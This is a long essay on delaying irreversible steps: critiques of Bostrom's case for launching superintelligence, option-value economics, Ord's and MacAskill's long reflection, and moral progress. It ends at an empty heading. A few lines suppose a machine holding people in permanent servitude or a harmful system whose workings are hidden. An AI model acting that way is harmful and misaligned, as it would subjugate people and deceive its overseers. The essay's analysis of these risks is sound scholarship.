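Bostrom's first model adds up years of life without regard to who receives them. He notes that the launch risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. Critics raised the case of a machine that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Without the launch, eight billion people with 40 years left each would have 320 billion years in total. The 240 million survivors of the launch would have 336 billion, so the launch scores higher in the model, even though almost everyone would regard it as mass murder.

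Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that this doesn't make the risk acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that a massacre would leave the survivors with everything and the victims with nothing. Yet his gamble is worse than the massacre in one way, because survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild, while nobody could do so after a failed launch. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations therefore has a reason to prefer the massacre, which most people think is monstrous.

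In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Some critics fear that a launch could leave people in permanent servitude to the machine or to whoever controls it. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after success would be good, the highest risk worth taking in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

A heart patient can refuse an operation, but in Bostrom's comparison a planner decides for eight billion patients, many of whom feel well. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

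Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where the risks of AI are a central issue. He doesn't ask for the individual consent that doctors need from patients, because no project that affected the whole world could go ahead if everyone had a veto, and anyone without one would face the danger without having agreed to it.

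Requiring consent doesn't always favour waiting. A cancer patient who would die during a forty-year ban hasn't agreed to the ban either, and a treaty that stops other people from developing a cure blocks help rather than merely failing to provide it. Most people still think it worse to kill someone who refused a risk than to let someone die of a disease, so the two complaints don't carry equal weight. A vote would give the decision a legitimacy that Bostrom's planner lacks, though the young might outvote the old.

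### What people want besides a long life

Häggström thinks most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey to support this. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a risk of extinction of up to 2 per cent from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

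People also want things that a count of their own healthy years leaves out. They may want a world they can understand, or want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom's point that love for children and love for parents cancel out covers only relatives who are already alive, so it doesn't address the hope for great-grandchildren. When critics raised this, he replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste safely. That is true, but it shows only that people care less about later generations than about themselves. Leaving those generations out of the calculation assumes that people don't care about them at all.

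Häggström is also angry about how the paper handles this omission. Bostrom writes that he considers only existing people and leaves other perspectives for later work, which Häggström calls a kind of "deniability clause" for reckless advice. Bostrom does state that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. In the online discussion he went further and said that he would not argue that the person-affecting standard was correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several ethical theories.

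Even a small concession to the other parties delays the launch considerably. Suppose the delegates' machine has a 50 per cent risk today and research reduces that risk at a rate of 5 per cent a year. If only the living count, under Bostrom's formula the delegates would launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32 per cent, and the average person alive today could expect another 770 years. If people gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, the delegates could wait nearly 22 years and launch at a risk of 17 per cent. If humanity's survival alone mattered, they would wait 65 years, until the risk was 2 per cent.

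## The value of keeping options open

The delegates can't undo a launch of their machine, but if they hold off this year, they can still launch it next year. Waiting would have some value even if research never made the machine safer, because people might find out how dangerous it is before they commit. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until people learn more.

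### From forests to factories

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to a paper by Claude Henry in the same year. A planner can turn an old forest into farmland at any time, but can't turn the farmland back into an old forest. Suppose nobody yet knows what the forest is worth, but people will learn this later. A planner who compares only the average value of the forest with the value of the farmland will clear the forest too readily, because the comparison ignores the chance to decide later with better information. An irreversible step can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of acting, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

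Businesses face the same choice. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that a firm usually can't recover what it has invested but can often delay investing. He and Avinash Dixit built a theory of investment on this in a 1994 book. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected profit of $100 in present value. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises increases that to $295, even though the firm gives up the first year's sales.

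### A worked example

Suppose the delegates' launch is worth +100 with probability 0.8 and −300 otherwise, while never launching is worth 0. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average. If the delegates wait until they know the truth, they will launch only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average, minus the value lost by delaying. They should wait if delaying loses less than 60, the average loss they avoid by not launching a harmful machine.

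This gain has two standard definitions. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that they can differ, although *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) treated them as equivalent. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's quasi-option value is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of the better of launching now and waiting to learn, minus the value of the better of launching now and never launching. If delay costs 10, quasi-option value is 70 − 10 = 60 and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 70 − 20 = 50. If delay costs 70, quasi-option value is still 60 because the information would be just as useful, but Dixit and Pindyck's option value is zero because the delegates would do better to launch at once.

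The gain shrinks quickly if the delegates learn less, or make less use of what they learn.

| What happens during the wait | Value of waiting, before the cost of delay | Highest cost of delay worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| They learn the truth and act on it | 80 | 60 |
| They run a test that is right 90% of the time | 66 | 46 |
| They learn the truth but launch regardless half the time | 50 | 30 |
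| They run a test that is right 75% of the time | 45 | 25 |
| They learn nothing | 20 | 0 |

If the delegates learn nothing, they face the same gamble later and are worse off for the delay. A test that is right no more than 57 per cent of the time is also worthless, because even after a bad result they would do better to launch than to give up.

There are few real measurements of option value, but they suggest that it varies a great deal from case to case. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, 158 people surveyed about cleaning up a lake in Iowa valued the chance to learn for another year before committing themselves at more than three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvement.

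The argument for changing slowly depends on four premises: the step is irreversible, waiting brings relevant knowledge, later decision-makers will use that knowledge well, and waiting itself closes few options.

### Whether the step is irreversible

Suppose the delegates could switch off a harmful machine after losing only 30 instead of 300. Launching now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, and waiting would be better only if the delay lost them less than 6. Many real steps fall between these cases. MichaelA (2023) points out in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that an action's effects may fade on their own, or people may be able to partly undo them.

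It can also be hard to tell which step is irreversible. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research itself as irreversible, because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. If so, Bostrom's advice to build superintelligence quickly and then pause before launching it means taking one irreversible step early to delay another.

The economist Robin Hanson points out that ordinary social change is already practically irreversible. People's choices influence one another, and within a few decades many small changes can add up to one that is extremely hard to reverse. A country that has built its suburbs around cars, for example, could in principle rebuild them around trams, but it almost certainly won't. Hanson thinks that preventing all such change for centuries would require something that could be called a world government, though he allows that people might slow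 change in a few areas for a limited time.

This is a strong objection to a general rule against irreversible change. It is weaker against delaying the machine, which, unlike most social changes, carries a one in five chance of disaster. If the worst result of an irreversible step were a loss of 30, taking it now would be worth 74, the same as taking a much more dangerous step that people could reverse in time. Irreversibility is a good reason to wait only when the possible loss is large and people have a real chance of finding out whether it will happen.

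### Whether waiting teaches anything

Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Their critics replied that people sometimes learn only by developing. An oil company, for example, can't be sure how much oil lies under the seabed until it drills. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but think such cases are unusual in environmental decisions, since biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. They add that the amount of development needed to learn matters a great deal. If a few test wells would show how much oil there is, people have a reason to drill those wells, but not to develop the whole coast.

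Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies the same distinction to AI. In the model, the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to how widely people use the technology. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful and also doing damage of 3 in each period. The second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. Using the technology everywhere for one period loses 0.2 on average, but people then know whether to continue. The 60 per cent chance of a harmless second period is worth 0.54, so the whole plan is worth 0.34. People should therefore adopt the technology everywhere at once if they can withdraw it later, and not at all if they can't.

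If the chance of harm is only 30 per cent and people can't withdraw the technology, they do best to start at about 59 per cent of full scale and expand if no harm appears. Gans is considering harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which people would survive and could study. If a machine killed everyone in a full-scale trial, nobody would be left to learn from it.

When knowledge does come with time, caution at the start makes more sense. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that society should then adopt a risky technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that what people learn over time and what they learn from use can depend on each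 other, because later evidence may change how people interpret earlier results. For example, people might see the results of a small trial as harmless after a year but alarming after ten.

However, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution when people decide how far to go, not just whether to go. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the earlier conclusions need changing in that case. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for restraint holds more widely than economists had thought, but can fail when people are very reluctant to give up consumption in one period for more in another.

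### Whether later deciders will choose well

People who launch the machine half the time whatever the evidence shows still get some value from waiting, but that value depends most on when they ignore the evidence. Suppose the delegates' successors always launch the machine, whether it is good or harmful, perhaps because the owners of a harmful machine have the most to gain from hiding what it does. They make the right decision 80 per cent of the time, yet waiting is worth only 20 minus the loss from delay, the same as if they had learned nothing.

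A forum post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, challenges the idea of preventing extinction so that later generations can decide whether humanity's future is worth having. It argues that in the worst futures, the people or machines in charge probably won't be able or willing to stop. It quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, whose decisions would be worse than ours. Lukas Gloor, also quoted in the post, agrees that people often exaggerate the option value argument, but he still gives it some weight, partly because our descendants will know more about the world.

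A delay therefore has to protect good decision-making as well as the choice itself. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls preventing autocracy a key way to keep options open, and suggests measures such as multiple suppliers of military AI and oversight by several branches of government. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who promises to be strict but may later have good reason to change course. Among policies that protect equally well against the worst case, their adjustable speed limit is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon. But this result assumes the regulator wants what is best for society, so it offers no protection against one who doesn't.

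### What waiting makes permanent

Waiting also has irreversible effects. If the delegates later learn that the machine was safe, they can't bring back the people who died in the meantime or reach the galaxies that have receded. MichaelA mentions a more ordinary loss, that an opportunity to change policy may not return. In climate policy, the OECD points out, money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but so may whatever the warming destroys while governments wait for better science.

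In the worked example, all these losses count against waiting. Suppose they add up to 3 a year, and the delegates will know the truth in ten years. Waiting is then worth 80 − 30 = 50, well above the 20 from launching now. If it takes twenty years to learn the truth, waiting is no better than launching now. If the deciders would ignore the evidence half the time, waiting loses its advantage at ten years. Even if the wait reveals the whole truth and everyone acts on it, a delegate who wants to wait forty years has to show that the losses are less than 1.5 a year.

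The delegates may not know when the evidence will arrive. If each year of delay loses 3 units of value, they should wait only if the chance of getting the evidence each year is above 5 per cent. If they wait a long time without getting it, they would have reason to doubt that the chance was ever that high.

### When people are unsure what to value

People may know exactly what a step will do and still be unsure whether it would be good. A forest, for example, might matter much more to later generations than to us. A 1992 report, *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets*, finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason to conserve such things, and that under some conditions it has the same effect as a lower discount rate. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book, Stein describes a similar argument that we should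 avoid fixing our values in place for later generations, because they will probably have greater insight than we do.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill recommends acting as if we had almost no idea what the best possible future would look like. He wants to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society could find its way to a nearly ideal future, whatever that turned out to be.

The worked example can cover this case if 0.8 is the chance that people would approve of the step after careful thought. But it is harder to say what counts as learning. Engineers can test whether a machine fails, while people whose values have changed may have discovered something or may simply have come to like different things. If their values have only drifted, waiting lets later people have what they want but gives the delegates no reason to expect a better decision. MacAskill suggests that someone who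 doubts that there are moral facts can ask what they would prefer after ideal reflection. That gives moral learning a clear meaning, although actual people may not reflect so well. A commenter on the forum post about option value doesn't trust humanity to choose as the commenter would, and expects it often to choose the exact opposite.

Uncertainty about values is a good reason to avoid destroying things that might be valuable under many moral views, such as a species. It is a weaker reason to postpone a cure for cancer, because hardly anyone expects later generations to conclude that cancer was good.

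### Commitments that expire

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after, say, twenty years unless people renew them. If AI were doing much of society's thinking, the period might instead depend on the amount of computing done. He thinks this would be especially useful for questions people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own resources in space.

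Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal in a letter to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill notes that this argument wouldn't apply if the living were immortal, but suggests that, over long enough periods, we should perhaps treat a person's later self as someone else. That would matter if the delegates' machine let people live for 1,400 years.

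MacAskill's practical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and after five years governments started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This is encouraging evidence that an expiry date can make a treaty easier to sign, but it comes from one project, in which a bad first agreement would have been unfair rather than catastrophic.

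MacAskill concedes that groups might spend enormous resources competing for influence whenever a law came up for renewal. The delegates face a more serious problem if they fail to agree on a renewal. If their ban on launching lapses, any government could take the irreversible step the ban was meant to delay. If the machine stays off until they agree to launch it, a single stubborn government might keep it off for ever. Permission to take an irreversible step can't really be temporary either, since a twenty-year licence to settle other star systems would expire long after the ships had left.

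Expiry dates therefore work best for rules whose effects people can still change when the rules end, such as voting shares in an international laboratory. For the launch itself, the delegates could set a deadline for reviewing the evidence, but keep the machine off until they make a new decision. They would still need to agree in advance on what evidence would be enough, which is close to what the delegate who wanted conditions asked for. MacAskill also considers rules that take effect only when a set condition is met, such as limits on claiming resources in space that start once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's.

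### Delaying one step or slowing everything

Suppose that delaying the machine loses 10 units of value, and that the delegates will learn the truth about it and act on it. Delaying is then worth 50 more than launching now. Now suppose they slow everything, including 99 ordinary technologies that people could easily withdraw if they proved harmful, and each of these delays loses 1 unit. The general slowdown loses 99 to gain 50. If it also slows the research that would have revealed the truth about the machine, it may lose the 50 as well.

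There is a much stronger case for delaying the settlement of other star systems. Rival claims could be impossible to undo once settlers had spread out, while waiting a year would put only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies out of range. The wait also wouldn't keep sick people from getting treatment. MacAskill suggests that new space laws and treaties include a clause making travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement, an idea he credits to Ord. Governments would give up almost nothing by adding the clause now, but he thinks they give such proposals little attention because they don't expect rapid expansion into space within the next few decades.

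MacAskill makes a case for a broader slowdown if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. People might then face many hard-to-reverse decisions at once, and slowing the whole process would give them more time to consider each one. A broad slowdown is reasonable when nobody can tell in advance which steps will matter, or when the danger comes from many small changes of the kind Hanson describes. But it would have to leave people free to study the dangers and treat the sick, and people would lose more with each harmless technology it held back.

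## A long period of reflection before irreversible steps

Some philosophers have proposed waiting far longer than forty years, and for a different reason. The delegates want to know when their machine will be safe enough to launch. MacAskill coined the term "the long reflection" for a period in which humanity, already safe, would work out what is worth aiming for before doing anything it couldn't undo.

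### Ord's three stages

In *The Precipice*, Ord considers what humanity would do if everyone could coordinate and cared about its long-term interests. He recommends that people first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", then hold the long reflection, and only then try to achieve humanity's full potential, for example by settling other star systems.

To survive in the long run, a civilization needs to keep lowering its existential risk or hold it at a tiny level. *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes the book at length, gives Ord's example of a civilization that cuts its existential risk to 1 per cent a century and holds it there. On average it lasts another 100 centuries, only 5 per cent of the time humanity has already existed. If it keeps reducing the risk by a tenth every century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so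 on, it has a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The post adds that a constant risk would also be safe enough if it were tiny, such as 1 in 100 trillion a year, which comes to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

Ord thinks these continual reductions may not need ever greater effort, because a good institution can protect people for many centuries and the supply of dangerous new technologies may run out.

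A rough calculation shows why security has to come first. Suppose reflection would make the future 10 per cent better. It is worth holding only if the chance of a catastrophe during it is below about 9 per cent. At the delegates' background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative risk would reach that limit after 95 years. For a reflection of 10,000 years, the hazard would have to be below about 1 in 100,000 a year.

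### How long it would last and what would stop

Proposed lengths differ enormously. Most of those below come from *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum.

| Proposed by | Year | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, in one interview | 2018 | 10,000 years or more |
| MacAskill, in another interview | 2018 | perhaps a million years |
| Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI | 2019 | thousands or millions of years |
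| Hilary Greaves and colleagues | 2019 | perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Ord | 2020 | centuries or more |
| MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* | 2022 | many centuries |

MacAskill defends such lengths by comparing them with humanity's possible lifespan. If humanity could last a billion years, 10,000 years of thought would be the same share of its life as seven hours of a person's eighty years. Delay would also lose very little, since so few of the reachable galaxies slip out of range each year. This shows that humanity would lose little by reflecting for a very long time once it was safe, but gives no reason to think that the work would take that long.

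Ord wants people to be confident of their broad aims before each bold step that might irreversibly determine much of humanity's future. His examples include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt new biological forms. Settling other stars is the clearest case, because nobody can recall a fast ship once it has left, and a single small probe that copied itself could eventually take over a whole star system. Other candidates are sending signals to alien civilizations and building a superintelligence that nobody could later correct.

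Much else would continue during the reflection. MacAskill expects a reflecting society to have technology far beyond ours and to have dealt with poverty. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes his goal as a "morally exploratory world". Different societies would try different ways of living, and fairly free migration between them would give some evidence of which ones worked. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest. But he doesn't make clear how much economic growth a reflecting society would allow, and several objections depend on that.

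### What reflection could achieve

Past moral mistakes are a reason to reflect before taking irreversible steps. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still concluded that slavery was justified because some people couldn't live well without it. MacAskill infers that we are probably making errors just as bad. *For A Deep Reflection*, an online essay, imagines societies settling space with their morals unchanged. People a few hundred years ago might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and people today might spread factory farming.

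Philosophers often describe moral reflection as a search for what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and revises either until they fit together. For example, someone who believes in maximizing total years of life has to consider a hypothetical machine that would kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. They can drop the principle, add a rule against killing, or accept the killing. All three can produce a consistent view, so two careful people may reach different equilibria.

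One way to determine which view is right is to ask what an idealized version of a person would value, one who knew all the relevant facts and had thought for as long as necessary. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) raises three difficulties for this approach, which Carlsmith had been inclined to accept. It may be circular, because choosing what counts as an ideal version already requires values. It may give no definite answer, because equally well-informed versions of the same person could disagree. It can also make people passive, as though their task were to find out what someone else had already decided. Carlsmith thinks people can choose how much authority to give their idealized selves but must in the end create who they become. If so, the long reflection might end with a choice that people could not settle by thinking further.

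A whole society also has to reach some agreement. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would bring most people to the same moral view. People agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty, they will have to decide what to use them for. A person who cares only about pleasure might want a future of uniform bliss, while one who cares about satisfying people's preferences might find little in it to value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who set out from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

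Past moral progress gives only weak grounds for expecting agreement. Some of it came from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Other progress came because mistreated people organized and protested, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do.

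If there are objective moral truths, careful thinkers are more likely to find the same ones. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such truths to look strange to most people, who might refuse to act on them. Wealth may not make people much more willing to do so. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their combined fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return. If there are no objective moral truths, people have little reason to settle every detail in the same way. Even two utilitarians would still have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences was best.

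This disagreement matters most if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe. If many different futures are nearly as good, rough agreement would be enough.

They put more hope in bargaining. People with ordinary moral views might turn the Milky Way into the kind of utopia they like, while total utilitarians took the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. In 2018 MacAskill suggested dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade. By Ord's count of reachable galaxies, ten billion people would get two each. A long reflection might therefore produce a treaty instead of a shared philosophy, and that might take less than ten thousand years.

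### Objections to stopping everything

Crawford, the progress writer, objects that halting material progress would mean losing all the lives that new technology could have saved. He asks where the world would have been during the Covid pandemic if people had paused to reflect in 2010 instead of founding Moderna and BioNTech. He also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which research is safe or useful, since nobody who first studied electromagnetic radiation could have foreseen medical imaging. He quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that most collapsed civilizations could have saved themselves with a little more knowledge, and very few with more caution.

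Crawford said he hadn't read Ord's own account, which addresses part of the objection. In that account, humanity would develop vaccines and other protection while it was still making itself safe, before the long reflection began. The civilizations in Deutsch's argument also could not have destroyed all of humanity, so their history is a poor guide to technologies that could. A ban on leaving the solar system would deprive almost no patients of a cure. But Crawford's doubt about prediction applies to any wider ban, because someone would have to decide which research might lead to an irreversible step.

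Another critic likens the long reflection to a great stagnation and argues that it would make people worse at thinking. Hunters, armies and companies that misunderstand the world tend to fail, which rewards careful reasoning. Without growth or competition, ideas might spread because they were fun to believe or because their followers punished doubters. One person's gain would also be another's loss, so people would use moral arguments to win a larger share. The critic points out that Japan shut out the world for more than two centuries without making any great intellectual advance, and concludes that reflection should happen alongside growth and expansion into space.

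However, competition tests beliefs about the physical world much better than beliefs about right and wrong. Societies that kept slaves, for example, won many wars. Ord proposes a culture of rigorous debate, in which true ideas would be more likely to spread. Universities already try to provide this, but the critic thinks they have become more vulnerable to bad ideas than businesses have. Migration would be a useful check, but the critic notes that MacAskill also suggests limiting countries' populations, which might force the society most people wanted to join to turn them away.

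These worries have much less force if only interstellar travel has to wait, since companies would still compete and scientists would still run experiments. Hanson's complaint that ordinary social change is itself practically irreversible is also much weaker in that case, because a society could delay interstellar travel without restricting most other change.

### Objections that also apply to a narrow ban

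Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach the point where a long reflection could start. Removing nearly all existential risk might require irreversible decisions about world government or advanced AI, the very decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. The delegates have this problem if their machine is the only way to end the background hazard. They must then either launch it before the long reflection or spend the reflection exposed to the hazard.

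This is a strong objection to keeping security and reflection strictly separate. But the delegates could launch the machine to make the world safe and leave the stars alone until later, as long as the machine didn't decide what to do with the stars for them. Ord likewise wants to reach security with the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

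Stocker also expects that prolonging the reflection would require authoritarian institutions, because many people would have to give up things they wanted. A narrow ban gives fewer people a reason to break it, but one successful launch could be enough to defeat it. If there were a 1 per cent chance each century that somebody successfully launched a probe, the ban would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. The coordinated world has to do more than sign an agreement, because about 400 later generations would have to keep it.

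Another danger is that the reflection might never end. Hanson thinks people would get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Stocker asks why a society that had managed 10,000 years of shared philosophy would ever want to stop.

This is a serious objection even to a ban on interstellar travel alone. A 1 per cent chance that the ban never ended would lose as many galaxies, on average, as waiting 50 million years. People could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on how the ban would end. They might keep it for as long as new arguments were changing minds, up to some maximum, and then divide the resources of space by a method they had chosen at the start. However, a group that liked its share under that method would have little reason to agree to anything else.

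Stocker's last main objection is that moral philosophy may not advance without practical experience. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* similarly argued that each step of reasoning can be wrong, so people need to check their conclusions by trying things. If an argument has ten steps, each 95 per cent likely to be sound, the whole has only about a 60 per cent chance of being sound. A narrow ban would leave people free to test most of their ideas on Earth, but they couldn't fully test those about life around other stars. Settlements within the solar system, which others could still reach and influence, might provide some of the evidence.

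### From the long reflection to viatopia

By 2025 MacAskill was describing the long reflection as only one possible form of viatopia, a state from which society could steer towards a nearly ideal future. In 2026 he proposed viatopia as the goal for the transition to superintelligence. The name means "by way of this place", and he compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb to look around, knowing this will help even if they don't know their destination.

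MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, although later generations have usually found such ideals appalling. Protopians, a term from the writer Kevin Kelly, deal with the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill thinks the protopian approach won't be enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once and people have to decide which to tackle first.

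He borrows from Rawls the idea of primary goods, things that people want whatever else they want. For a society, he suggests, these might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. Because abundance and science are part of the goal, Crawford's objection and the worry about stagnation become much weaker.

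The broader idea of viatopia gives less guidance, though. A commenter asked when someone aiming for viatopia would act differently from a protopian, since both would pursue most of the same goods. MacAskill's example is the choice between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing down to become wiser and better coordinated. His list includes reasons for both but no way to weigh them. He also wants a viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn, which could make design mistakes hard to correct.

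Reflection could be ongoing rather than a separate period. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt, who avoids the term "long reflection" because people might keep reflecting into the deep future as new questions arise. Aldred thinks humanity might reasonably start expanding before it had finished reflecting. But settlers many light years apart would find it hard to make decisions together, so humanity would still have to decide early how to share out space.

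### Whether AI could shorten the wait

*For A Deep Reflection* accepts that nobody can freeze progress for a thousand years while people think, and maintains that Ord never meant his proposal to be so exact. It argues that AI might eventually do more moral thinking in a few years than people could do in 1,000. It also argues that anyone who doubts that more reflection would help should want less than we have now, because we are unlikely to have hit on exactly the right amount. This is a fair argument for some extra reflection, but it doesn't show how much would be useful.

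The hope is more plausible if ethics has advanced slowly because few people have worked on it and the problems are hard for human minds. Human Progress' *Heinlein's Wager Against Nihilism Toward Moral Discovery* suggests that moral philosophy may still be at an early stage, like physics before Newton. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to find moral arguments no human would have thought of, and to clear up disagreements caused by factual mistakes or bad logic. They imagine each person running billions of simulations of what they would conclude after millions of years of thought. But people who began with different values, or chose differently trained advisers, could still reach different conclusions.

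How much time AI would save depends on how much of the reflection is argument. Suppose reflection would take a thousand years, with 900 spent on argument and 100 on trying out ways of living. If AI made the argument a thousand times faster, that part would take about eleven months, but the trials would still take a century. The shorter wait would matter a great deal if humanity weren't yet secure. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the 101 years, compared with 37 per cent for the full thousand.

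Some of those trials can't go much faster. If people want to know how children turn out under a new kind of family or school, they have to wait for the children to grow up. Migration shows which societies people prefer only after they have had time to live in them. Simulations might supply some of this knowledge, but people would have to trust that simulated lives were enough like real ones. A comfortable world might also change what people learned. One philosopher writing about such reflection notes that people often form their deepest moral commitments in response to urgent suffering, and a society that had ended most of it might form different ones.

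Consent also takes time. The Forethought essay compares someone hearing what their own far more reflective self had concluded to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC hearing about the importance of online privacy. Even if the conclusion is correct, the listener may see no reason to act on it. In 2018 MacAskill called it reckless to tell an AI to work out what was right and then do it. He preferred that AI systems offer arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgments and handed over decisions gradually, if at all. Change would then go no faster than people could understand the arguments.

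In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) thinks a lack of time to think isn't the main problem, whether people or machines do the thinking. Dai lists eight human flaws that may be hard to fix even with AI's help, including overrating one's own skill at philosophy and strategy, caring a great deal about status, and falling for flattery and plausible arguments. Dai proposes a "Long Self-Correction" in which people would try to fix such flaws before using extremely powerful technology. Dai's main reason for hope is that humanity has somehow made progress on these problems over a very long time.

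A critic replied that concern for status also motivates people to get things done, and that the real obstacle is poor large-scale coordination. A coordinated world would have removed much of that obstacle, but its people could still be vain and easy to persuade. Fast AI advice might then lead them to agree on a mistake within a few years, before anyone had lived with the results.

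## Whether moral change should be slowed too

The delegates could extend their treaty from machines to laws and customs. Suppose one proposes that no major moral reform take effect until people have considered it for forty years. This resembles the caution they already apply to dangerous technology, but the people a reform is meant to help would have to endure the harm it would end for another forty years.

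Moral change is any lasting change in what a society treats as right, wrong or valuable, and moral progress is such change for the better. Values can also drift through fashion, imitation or chance without improving. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) describes a broad and a narrow definition of progress. The broad one counts any morally desirable change. The narrow one requires people to bring the change about by using or improving their moral abilities, so a country makes no moral progress when its tyrant happens to die of cancer. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) similarly say that an architect who improves a house by making random changes hasn't made progress in designing it. The distinction matters for pace because a lucky improvement gives no reason to expect the next change to be good.

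### Telling progress from drift

A moral change may alter the standard by which people judge it, whereas people who preferred an old battery can still measure whether a new one stores more energy. Philosophers have proposed fixed standards, such as total happiness or how many people and animals a society counts as mattering. Sauer and colleagues prefer to use several at once, like Martha Nussbaum's list of ten things every person should be free to do or be. A list is less likely to miss something important, but it doesn't settle whether a society has improved when it gains freedom and loses community. *A Working Definition of Moral Progress* suggests looking for a lasting rise in average welfare, but an average can rise while a minority is miserable, and surveys can't measure the welfare of farm animals.

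Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, offers a simpler test, which he names after John Stuart Mill: which way of living do people prefer once they have tried both? He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back, but France restored slavery in its colonies in 1802, eight years after abolishing it. The people France enslaved again had also lived both ways, and many of them fought to stay free, so the test works only if it includes everyone affected.

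Sauer's test also works only after the change, when the people judging it may have changed too. Few people in rich countries want to go back to having six children. Under the test, that would count in favour of small families, but Robin Hanson sees the fall in births as a sign that our culture has gone wrong.

### Reasons for patience

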